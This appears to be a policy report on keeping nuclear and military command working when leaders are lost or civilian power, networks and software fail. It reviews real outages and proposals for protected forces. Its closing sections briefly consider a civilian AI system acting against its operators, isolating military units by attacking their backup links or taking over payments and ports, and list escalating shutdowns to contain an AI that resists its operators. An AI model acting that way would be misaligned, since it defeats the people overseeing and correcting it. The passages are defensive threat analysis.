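Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, and the president needs nobody's consent. Officers who receive the order check that it is genuine, and they should refuse an illegal one, but they cannot veto a lawful order they think unwise.

If the president dies, authority passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet in a fixed order. The law is clear, but people under stress can get it wrong. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House while the vice president flew back to Washington. He described himself as next in line after the vice president, skipping the two congressional leaders who came before him. The telephones were working that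 day, but after an attack, or weeks into a blackout, officials might not know which successors were alive, and two in different bunkers could each believe that they were president.

Officers identify the president by codes on a card that the president or an aide carries. General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his 2010 memoir that Bill Clinton's codes had once been missing for months before anyone at the Pentagon found out. If he was right, positive control was seriously compromised, and nobody noticed because nobody needed the codes. A code is also weak evidence of identity, since it shows only that the sender has it.

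Further down the chain, the *two-person rule* bars anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. According to Harvey, it covers maintenance and transport as well as launch, and the people involved must stay in a reliability programme that each base runs for its own staff. The rule works only if the second person checks. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone realised. Several teams had handled the missiles, and each apparently assumed that they carried no warheads.

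A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which the people guarding the weapon normally do not have. It works even when they are tired or make wrong assumptions. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed in NATO countries, where an ally's troops or a rogue officer might otherwise have used one. Submarines went without them for decades because a crew cut off from the shore could not have received the code. The US Navy reportedly began to require an outside code in the 1990s. British submarine crews still do not need one, so their main safeguard against unauthorized use is their own discipline.

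In a civilian collapse lasting months, the locks would probably keep working, but the two-person rule and the reliability programme would be harder to maintain if staff stopped coming to work. A commander with half the usual certified staff would have to leave some weapons unattended, lock them away or relax the rules.

### Three answers to the loss of leaders

All these safeguards depend on somebody at the top being alive and reachable. If a first strike could kill or isolate that person, an enemy might hope to escape retaliation. Governments have responded to this risk in three main ways.

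Declassified records show that US President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they had no time to reach him. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander facing a large Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy kept the arrangement anyway, and Lyndon Johnson narrowed it in 1968. Whether any such delegation exists now is secret.

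Britain relies on a decision the prime minister makes in advance. On taking office, each prime minister writes four identical *letters of last resort*, one for the safe of each missile submarine. The commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter reportedly contains one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or join an allied navy. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office, so the contents of most remain secret.

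According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks before opening the letter is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. If Hennessy is right, a civilian collapse could produce some of the same evidence as a nuclear attack. The commander would also listen for naval broadcasts and presumably apply other tests, so silence from the BBC would not be enough to justify opening the letter. But the Navy would still have good reason to keep its transmitters running through a long blackout, even if it had no orders to send.

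The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. The best accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009). By their account, leaders who feared an attack would first switch the system on. It would monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the general staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the general staff, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, which would broadcast the launch order to missiles across the country.

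Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who was unsure about a warning could switch it on and wait. He also said the Soviet leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Other accounts describe the system as fully automatic, and outsiders cannot confirm which is correct. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter existed and was on duty, but he did not explain how much of it depended on people.

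| Answer | Who decides after the leaders are gone | Documented | Reported or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| American delegation | Named senior commanders | Instructions from the 1950s and 1960s | Whether any apply today |
| British letters | The prime minister in advance, or the submarine's commander | That the letters exist | Their contents and the exact tests for opening them |
| Perimeter | Duty officers in a bunker, on most accounts | That it exists and was on duty in 2011 | Its sensors, its current state and how automatic it is |

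North Korea has published a cruder rule. Its nuclear law of September 2022 requires that a strike be launched "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch the strike.

Delegation probably keeps the most human judgement, since a living commander can weigh what is happening, but it lets more people make the decision and risks the weapons being used by someone the leader would not have chosen. The letters preserve the leader's own judgement, but the leader made it years before the event. Perimeter, if Yarynich was right, keeps a person in the decision but gives that person almost no information except the system's own report. None of the three obviously provides for ending the war. Harvey includes messages to cease hostilities among those the American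 system must be able to send, but by the time a submarine commander opens a letter, there may be nobody left to send him such a message.

### The argument for an American "dead hand"

In 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" on the website War on the Rocks. During the Cold War, they wrote, missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, which gave the United States time to react. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were reducing that time below what a president needs. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses people had decided on beforehand, and direct the forces.

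The American proposal goes further than Perimeter as Yarynich described it. Perimeter waits for explosions and then relies on officers in a bunker, while the proposed system would be fast enough to deal with the attack itself.

The proposal had few supporters. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and wanted AI in almost everything else, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. Luke O'Brien replied in War on the Rocks that the dead hand "should remain a dead issue". A strong technical objection is that nobody has real data on large nuclear attacks to train or test such a system on. Its designers would have to rely on simulations, and an error might first appear in a real crisis. An enemy could also try to trigger the system with false signals.

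The United States also probably does not need the speed. Harvey notes that American land-based missiles now carry one warhead each instead of three or ten, which makes them less attractive targets, and that a growing share of warheads is at sea. A president can therefore wait out an attack and still retaliate. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching missiles under attack, though he kept the option. A more serious problem is that an attack could kill the leaders outright. The dead hand addresses this, but delegation or letters would too, without giving the decision to a machine.

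A long civilian collapse makes the automated option look worse. The system would have to run for months while its sensors drifted, its spare parts ran out and its technicians left. Broken links to the leadership are one of the signs a dead hand is built to detect, and they would be common in those months. Requiring the system to detect nuclear explosions as well would help, if the detectors still worked.

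### Pledges to keep people in the decision

American commitments on AI and nuclear weapons differ in wording and legal force. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. This promise is broad because it covers the information a president receives as well as the order. But it was administration policy, so a later administration can drop it without asking Congress.

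Congress enacted a narrower statement of policy in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. As the Congressional Research Service summarises it, the section states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It covers how weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. An official who ignored it would have to answer questions in Congress, but the quoted language uses the word "should" and bans no particular system. The section also has much less to do with the advice that reaches the president than with how the president's decision is carried out.

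The only pledge to include a rival of the United States came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side agreed to inspections, which would be hard to design because inspectors would need to see each country's most secret software. Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022. Strategic Command made its own pledge in March 2026, but a military command cannot bind the president.

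A framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. That explicit prohibition seems to be gone, because in June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex that could contain a nuclear rule. It does require AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action, and it defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. No public evidence suggests that anyone in the government wants to let a machine order a nuclear strike.

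Congress has not filled the gap. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported in November that the House had passed its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 by four votes but the Senate had not taken up its own. Both bills would expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress finished them first.

### Weapons that lose contact with their operator

The main American rule for conventional weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The first version, from 2012, already listed "communications degradation" as a possible reason for a weapon to attack the wrong target, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

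What a weapon may do after its link fails depends on how the Pentagon classifies it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed aircraft or boat and loses contact, its design must prevent it from choosing new targets. It may still attack a target the operator chose before the link failed.

An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, so losing contact does not by itself stop it. Its designers have to make it finish within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get new instructions from an operator, which should mean breaking off when the link is down. Senior officials must approve most weapons of this kind before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review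 for urgent military need.

The directive therefore gives negative control priority for semi-autonomous weapons, which somewhat weakens positive control. If jamming or a blackout cuts thousands of links, thousands of drones become much less useful, and commanders will be tempted to use autonomous ones. This pressure has been visible in the war in Ukraine. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, as widely used there and reportedly able to pick targets by itself. They add that some weapons can switch between human-authorised and AI-run modes during a mission. Control of such a weapon depends on who may change the mode and whether the mode can change automatically when the link drops.

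Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. A week after the memorandum, Arizona senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and noted that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and similar terms interchangeably. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly released a new version by early December, so the rule on lost links may already have changed or may change soon.

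Other documents suggest that policy is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both may be true, since the doctrine concerns the future. Hegseth is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes together. An internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability.

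Monitoring is a safeguard only if the link works and someone is watching. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI encourage such monitoring, but they come from a non-binding memo. The office that teaches them had filled three of its 10 posts.

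### Deciding on bad information

Even a president who is alive, properly identified and in contact with every submarine could order a nuclear strike because of a false warning. In November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American warning command, displayed a large Soviet attack after data from a training exercise got into them. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused a similar false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because its sensors registered sunlight on clouds as missile exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack.

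Petrov was using background knowledge that the satellites did not have. Suppose that a warning system never misses a real attack and produces one convincing false alarm every 50 years, and that the chance of a real attack in an ordinary year is 1 in 1,000. The chance that a given alarm is real is then roughly

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.02) ≈ 5%.

In a crisis year with a 1 in 10 chance of attack, the same alarm would be real about 83% of the time. A leader facing a civilian collapse might reasonably think that a crisis had begun, because the blackout could be the enemy's first move. But if failing equipment and tired staff also made false alarms ten times as frequent, the alarm would be real only about 33% of the time. These numbers are invented, mainly to show that the right response depends on the chance of attack and the rate of false alarms, and nobody would know either well in a collapse.

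Harvey lists questions that a president might ask during a limited nuclear attack, including whether the attack was accidental, "How do you know the information you are providing is accurate?" and "Right now, to whom am I talking?" The last question is reasonable when the line is poor, and more so now that software can imitate a voice.

AI summaries could make the answers less reliable without removing anyone's authority. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models advising commanders may drift in ways operators cannot detect, and that commanders may defer to faulty advice. They want oversight of systems that shape lethal decisions even when a person gives the final order. If a rule protects only the final order, a president could count as "in the loop" while approving a strike based on a summary that no human had checked.

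A shared summary could also undo the protection of checking satellites against radars. If one model reads both feeds and writes the report, a fault can cause it to misstate both, and the officers who receive the report may think they have two independent confirmations. In 1979, officers checked with the individual radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. Staff could do the same today if they kept direct lines to those stations and people there who could read the raw data.

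## What happened to military systems in real civilian failures

Unlike a black start exercise, in which a base chooses the day it loses power, a real civilian failure gives armed forces no warning. Several failures since 2021 have been large enough to show how forces cope without a service they normally use. Two were power failures, two cut off satellite internet in Ukraine, and two were software faults that affected organisations around the world.

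### Power failures in Texas and Iberia

In February 2021 a winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment in Texas. Their owners had not prepared much of this infrastructure for severe cold. Over 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power for several days, according to *Winter Storm URI 2021*, an after-action report on Harris County, which includes Houston. The storm also reached well beyond Texas, and *Winter weather causes more than a dozen military bases to close* (Thayer, 2021) listed closures from New York to Texas. Bases that close for bad weather normally keep essential staff at work, so the closures are weak evidence of lost capability.

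The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force bases take the load off commercial grid during severe* describes several bases switching to their own generators to relieve struggling utilities. Altus Air Force Base in Oklahoma disconnected from the grid, which freed 4.5 megawatts for the surrounding town. Offutt in Nebraska, where Strategic Command has its headquarters, cut its demand by 6 megawatts, enough for 3,900 homes. The generators evidently worked, but a base that gives up grid power voluntarily can usually reconnect if a generator fails.

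According to the same account, Brooke Army Medical Center in San Antonio moved to generators with "zero impact" on inpatient and trauma care. Sanchez (2021), in *Army hospital powers through record-breaking winter storms*, adds that the hospital limited its services for several days and postponed all non-urgent appointments and procedures. These accounts can both be true, because the hospital protected its most important work by putting off the rest. Most enclaves would also have to do this in a long collapse.

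Some bases ran short of water, which their generators could not fix. Dyess Air Force Base in west Texas had no water on 16 February because the nearby city's treatment plant had lost power. Barksdale in Louisiana, home to nuclear-capable B-52 bombers, asked people to conserve water because some places were using it faster than it was being supplied, according to Stars and Stripes' *Military bases in southern portions of US assess damage*. The Army's 14-day target covers water as well as energy, but a black start exercise cuts off only the electricity.

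The cold also damaged nearly 700 Army facilities and more than 1,300 privatised homes at four installations, according to Air Force Times' *Winter Storm Uri spotlights gaps in military base preparedness*. The U.S. Army's *The Power of the Patch Against a Winter Storm* said the Army expected repairs to take months. Fort Hood in Texas had more than 1,000 leaks and breaks but still sent drinking water to five nearby cities, Stars and Stripes reported. It sent 20 tanks of 400 gallons each, a small surplus that would give 8,000 people one gallon each.

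The Texas bases were also lucky that the grid did not fail completely. Its operator later said that it had come within about five minutes of total collapse, and that a restart could then have taken weeks, which is longer than the diesel on a typical base would last.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was complete but short. Pastucha (2025), in *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, reports that it affected 60 million people and that power took between six and 24 hours to return. Trains stopped, and airlines cancelled most flights. The Spanish government later blamed a technical failure, not an attack.

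Spain's Military Emergencies Unit went on alert within minutes and began handling civilian requests for fuel and generators. The defence ministry said the unit helped 7,117 people and gave out blankets, food and water. Its tanker trucks helped a hospital near Valencia run its generators. The unit clearly had working vehicles and fuel while civilians were short of both. But the unit specialises in disasters, and neither Spain nor Portugal appears to have published how many ordinary bases lost power or whether all their generators started.

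VilaWeb's *The Spanish army was deployed after the blackout* reported that armoured vehicles took up positions around a base in the same region in case the blackout was an attack. VilaWeb confirmed the location of one vehicle from a photograph, but neither of the two bases it contacted confirmed the deployment. If the report is right, some commanders treated a civilian failure as a possible first move by an enemy. Sending out a few vehicles is a fairly safe response because commanders can recall them.

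### Satellite internet in Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers broke into the system that manages modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, and used it to overwrite the modems' memory. Western governments blamed Russia. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, all on a part of the network meant mainly for consumers.

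Ukrainian military and police units used the network, according to government contracts described in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Restarting the modems did not help, and an official at the US National Security Agency said they had to go back to the factory. Many were still offline more than two weeks later, according to The National Interest's *Russo-Ukrainian War Highlights Cyber Threats to Satellite Communications*.

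Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first called the Viasat hack "a really huge loss in communications", but months later he said it had not had a huge effect on military communications. According to Zetter's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, his first remark was not specifically about the military, so the two statements may not conflict. EuRepoC (2023), a European research group that records cyber incidents, gives a plausible reason for the limited effect, which is that soldiers and police could rely mainly on analogue landlines and used digital links as an additional channel. On this account, they could still communicate because they had an older, different kind of connection, whether or not the military owned the lines.

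Within days of the invasion, Ukraine began receiving terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet network run by SpaceX. Its forces came to use them along the whole front, especially for drones. On the night of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. A Starlink vice president attributed the outage to a failure of internal software that ran the core network (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*).

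"Starlink is down across the entire front," wrote Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, during a global outage. Crews postponed some missions and flew others without a video feed, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). They also used strike drones for reconnaissance. The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications* reported that Brovdi called for more varied means of communication. In the same report, the founder of a system that combines video from thousands of drone crews warned against relying on cloud services to command units.

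Ukrainian forces therefore kept fighting, but less effectively. The front did not collapse in those hours. However, the outage may have weakened both sides, since Ukrainian officials had said that Russian troops were using Starlink too. A failure that affected only Ukraine, or one that lasted a week, would have been a much harder test.

### Faults at CrowdStrike and Microsoft

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file, but computers that kept crashing often could not download the correction, so technicians had to fix many by hand. The US patent office declared all its affected employees back online only on 30 July, 11 days after the update (USPTO, *CrowdStrike Outage Resolved*, 2024).

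During the CrowdStrike outage, several civilian agencies in Washington had problems, but the Defense Department reported none. General Charles Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that every report he had showed "no impact on DOD operations", according to Gulf News' *US federal agencies hit in outage caused by CrowdStrike glitch* (2024). In DefenseScoop's *DOD ‘monitoring’ networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage*, Transportation Command said it had no problems, and the Defense Health Agency said it did not use the affected software. The Navy declined to discuss its networks, though DefenseScoop learned that it was not reporting interruptions. The Army and the Air Force had not yet answered.

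The health agency escaped because it used different software, but that probably does not explain why the whole department did. CrowdStrike has said that it protects some of the Pentagon's most critical assets (Breaking Defense, 2024). Those computers may have received updates later than others or run an unaffected operating system. The timing may also have helped, because the faulty file went out between about midnight and 1:30 a.m. in Washington, when many office computers were off. The Pentagon has not explained publicly which of these factors mattered, so its escape is poor evidence that it would avoid harm from the next bad update.

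The largest comparable fault of 2026 began on 12 November, when Microsoft 365, a package of email and office services, failed in much of the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that handled email connections. Planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from another Microsoft service and the busiest hours in North America together triggered it, though none would normally have caused trouble on its own. More than 30 hours after the investigation began, Microsoft still could not say when it would fully resolve the problem (Millward, *Microsoft 365 Outage*, 2026).

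The fault also affected AI services. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reported that users had trouble with Microsoft's Copilot assistant and that tools connecting OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft accounts malfunctioned. An AI assistant can therefore become much less useful when it loses access to the user's mail and files, even if the model itself still works.

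Cuthbertson's *All the major organisations affected by the Microsoft outage* lists Australia's domestic intelligence agency and the US House of Representatives, but no armed force. The Pentagon had agreed in May to a $9.7 billion deal for Microsoft services. Cook (2026) wrote in *Microsoft outage comes after Pentagon signed $9.7b software deal* that it was unclear whether the outage had affected Pentagon operations. No defence ministry seems to have clarified this since. The Pentagon uses a separate government version of Microsoft 365, which may have protected it unless that version had the same defect.

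### The Cloud One breach

Two weeks later, Stone and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, that intruders had got into a system the Air Force runs on commercial clouds from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. Its applications handle pay, maintenance and munitions records, and one combines air-defence radar data from across North America. Like the 2010 missile outage in Wyoming, this military failure happened while civilian services were working normally.

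Staff reportedly found the intrusion into the Air Force's Cloud One platform during an upgrade. The Air Force then stopped moving administrative applications onto the platform and blocked updates to those already there, according to IBTimes UK's *US Air Force Cloud One Reportedly Breached* (2026). Blocking updates may have limited further damage, but it also left staff unable to fix newly disclosed flaws. DNA India's *US Air Force Cloud One hacked, Pentagon says systems safe* quotes an official who said all mission-critical operations would continue but did not specifically deny the breach. Most details come from Reuters' unnamed sources, and nobody has said publicly who the intruders were or whether they took anything.

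### How the cases compare

The table leaves out Cloud One because no civilian service failed.

| Failure | Cause | Duration | Military effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas grid, February 2021 | Frozen power equipment | Several days | Urgent work continued, but bases lost water and buildings | Stocks, outside help and luck |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Deliberate attack on modems | Over two weeks for many terminals | Limited, on Ukraine's later account | A separate link by landline |
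| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update | Withdrawn after 78 minutes, with days of repairs | None reported by the Pentagon | Some separate software, and probably luck |
| Iberian grid, April 2025 | Technical failure | 6 to 24 hours | Spain's emergency unit kept working, but the effect on bases is unpublished | Probably stocks |
| Starlink, July 2025 | Internal software failure | About 2.5 hours | Drone missions delayed or flown without video | Little separation, and luck that it was short |
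| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Hidden Windows defect | More than 30 hours | None reported, but no ministry statement found | Unknown, perhaps separation |

The two Ukrainian cases are the most useful to compare because the same armed forces lost satellite internet both times. The 2022 outage lasted far longer for many users but apparently did less military harm. By 2025, Ukraine's drone units were using Starlink for most of their daily work and had no equally good substitute. The war had also changed, which may explain some of the difference, but the comparison suggests that an alternative link protects a force mainly if people already use it.

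None of the power failures was a hard test of endurance. The Iberian blackout lasted a day at most, and a typical American base stores at least two days of fuel. At the failure rate Marqusee and colleagues estimated, a well-maintained generator has about a 1.4% chance of breaking down in 24 hours. The Texas test was longer, but some of the bases that did well could still return to a working grid.

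Civilians also did much of the repair. Utility workers restored the power, and engineers at CrowdStrike, SpaceX and Microsoft fixed their companies' software. The affected areas could also get help from places where things still worked. After the Texas storm, aircraft brought 80,000 bottles of water to San Antonio. In a national collapse lasting months, there might be no unaffected region to send help and no company engineers at work.

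Most of the evidence comes from the forces themselves, which have reasons to slant it. The Pentagon does not want to tell an enemy which fault would have hurt it. After the CrowdStrike failure, Brown said adversaries were probably studying it as a way to put "sand in the gears". Zhora had a similar reason to play down the Viasat attack during a war. Brovdi, by contrast, wanted alternatives to Starlink, and describing the damage frankly helped his case. Failures that seriously affected secret systems may never become public.

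Six cases are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if no force had lost any core military capability in any of them, and the cases were independent, a failure rate of up to 39% would still be consistent with the results at the 95% level. There is no public evidence that these events tested nuclear retaliation.

No AI system acted against its operators in any of these cases. The Viasat attack comes closest, because the attackers deliberately used a civilian management system to damage the equipment it controlled. But they damaged only one part of one network, and the landlines still worked. An AI system trying to isolate the same units could have looked for their second link and attacked it too.

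## Whether surviving military systems answer the claim

The civilian infrastructure failures since 2021 ended too soon to show how long a military capability would last without that infrastructure. Outsiders have to work that out from what each capability needs and what would run out first.

### The first input to run out

A missile force or a brigade needs power, fuel, parts, communications and people all at once, so its endurance is the shortest of five times:

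endurance = min(power, fuel, parts, communications, people).

Suppose a missile launch centre has fuel for six weeks, but its crew and any relief crew can keep going for only ten days (an invented figure). The centre can then operate for only ten days, and doubling its fuel would not extend that time.

When an input has several sources, the longest-lasting one determines how long the input is available. Suppose that after resupply stopped, a shore transmitter could reach submarines for 14 days, relay aircraft could reach them for 40, and no other link lasted longer. An American missile submarine with 90 days of food could then receive a launch order for only 40 days. After that, its missiles would still work, but nobody could order the crew to fire them.

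Uncertainty shortens these times further. If each of the five inputs had an independent 80% chance of lasting a month, the chance that all five did would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The true figure would probably be higher, because conditions that allow mechanics to reach a base also help fuel drivers. But a planner who judged each input separately would still be too confident that all five would last.

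The table applies this reasoning to the four kinds of civilian failure. "Documented" means a real event, routine operations or an official exercise showed the result. "Inferred" means the result follows from known stocks or design, and "unknown" means public evidence does not support a judgement.

| Capability | AI services stop | Grid and networks down for months | Civilian AI acts against its operators | Shared faulty model |
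|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | Almost no effect (inferred) | Patrols of up to 90 days (documented), then limited by repair (inferred) | Hard to reach at sea (inferred) | Unknown |
| Land-based missiles | Almost no effect (inferred) | Up to six weeks (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bombers | Little effect on a first mission (inferred) | One mission, perhaps a few weeks of them (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
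| Regional conventional operations | Slower staff work (inferred) | Weeks overseas, longer near home at a low pace (inferred) | Serious disruption (documented in exercises before 2013) | Late or misdirected supplies (inferred) |
| Help to civilian authorities | Little needed (inferred) | Useful for days (documented), too small for months (inferred) | Unknown | Helpers and helped both impaired (inferred) |

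All six unknowns concern hostile AI or a shared model. This is partly because armed forces publish more about their generators than about their software, and partly because Cold War planners were thinking about the loss of supply.

### Proposals for a small protected force

The exercise result in the table comes from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Small Pentagon teams, using attack tools that anyone could download, disrupted units so badly that organisers typically had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. This evidence is more than 13 years old. Defences may have improved since then, but attackers' tools have also improved.

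The board sorted attackers into six tiers. The bottom two exploit known flaws and the middle two find new ones. The top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in well-protected systems, for example by tampering with parts before delivery. The board put only a few countries at the top, including the United States, China and Russia. It concluded that protecting every military system against such attackers was neither feasible nor affordable.

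The board therefore proposed protecting a small part of the force very well. For example, the Air Force would select 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds, keep them apart from its ordinary aircraft, and give them no second mission. The board also suggested using submarines armed with cruise missiles, four of which could together carry more than 600 missiles. Orders would travel over the links built for nuclear command, as short messages modelled on emergency action messages.

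The protected force would also have its own command links and simplified operating systems held in war reserve, presumably basic software that crews would install if the usual version failed. In peacetime it would be slightly less capable than the rest of the force, because it would do without much of the support shared networks provide, but the board expected it to be far more capable under a serious cyberattack.

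The aim was to give a president a non-nuclear option after a catastrophic cyberattack. The board was not confident in the nuclear forces either, because most of their systems had never been assessed end to end against the most capable attackers. A 2007 Air Force study had covered only part of the problem for land-based missiles.

Four years later, the Defense Science Board (2017) called for a "thin line" of forces able to strike back after a cyberattack. It used the phrase more broadly than nuclear planners do, to cover cyber weapons and conventional long-range strike as well as nuclear forces. It named attack submarines with Tomahawk missiles, and heavy bombers with long-range missiles or very large bombs for buried targets. The board also wanted to protect the civilian infrastructure these forces depend on, particularly electricity, and to let the infrastructure's owners recover the cost.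 It advised against networking new nuclear weapons by default.

The 2017 report also warned that an enemy might attack water and power supplies to force American leaders to divert troops to relief work at home. The last row of the table therefore competes with the others for people and equipment, since a truck and driver delivering water to a city cannot deliver fuel to a missile field at the same time.

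Congress wrote part of this into law in December 2023. The United States Code's *Strategic cybersecurity program* covers four missions: nuclear deterrence and strike, selected long-range conventional strikes in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, offensive cyber operations, and missile defence of the United States. An office at the National Security Agency must look for flaws in every part of each mission, including its supporting infrastructure, and help fix them. It also reviews plans for new systems before the Pentagon commits to full development.

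The law is closer to the 2017 board's call for independent testers than to the 2013 board's call for an isolated force. It does not set aside any aircraft or submarines or require simplified operating systems, although the services could do both under their existing powers. The law also cannot show how many flaws the office has found or how many have been fixed.

Known flaws are not always fixed. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026) checked progress on weaknesses found in assessments that Congress ordered in the fiscal year 2017 defence act. According to MeriTalk's account of the audit, some high-risk weaknesses remained unresolved. The new programme has to build on those assessments.

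### How enclaves weaken the claim

The claim's last step infers military failure from military dependence on civilian supply. This would follow directly only if the military had no stocks. With stocks, a capability fails only if civilian supply stays down for longer than the capability can operate without it. A missile submarine would outlast most plausible blackouts, while an armoured brigade overseas might not last a month. The inference is therefore weak for nuclear retaliation and fairly strong for a large war abroad.

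Enclaves could also keep armed force in human hands. Chin and colleagues argue that control requires four things: the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough means to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose aims match. A president aboard a command aircraft with radar reports, a working radio and loyal crews would have all four, at least for retaliation. Control at a higher level can also survive the loss of control at a lower one. For example, a general staff might lose its supply software and still decide where the army goes. An AI system that had taken over payments and ports would not gain command of any missiles by doing so.

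The third argument concerns what a government would dare to do. Gruetzemacher divides the measures for containing an out-of-control AI system into three classes:

- **Class 0** affects at most a single data centre.
- **Class 1** shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network.
- **Class 2** shuts down power and production on a large scale.

He would have governments escalate through these classes in order against an AI system that is resisting its operators, with more senior approval at each step. He also argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know that society can survive it. His main examples are food, medicine and power, but the argument extends to defence, because a government that is about to black out its own country has to consider whether an enemy could take advantage.

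A simple model shows how much this might matter. Let p be the chance that the AI threat is real, L the loss that a shutdown would prevent, C the harm it would do to civilians, and V the expected cost of being poorly defended while it lasted. Ordering the shutdown is worthwhile if pL is greater than C + V, or

p > (C + V)/L.

With invented values of 100 for L, 40 for C and 10 for V, leaders would need to be more than 50% sure that the threat was real. If enclaves reduced V to zero, the threshold would fall to 40%. Halving C, the civilian harm, instead, while leaving V at 10, would lower it to 30%. Since a Class 2 shutdown would hurt so many civilians, stored food would probably make leaders more willing to act than additional bunkers would.

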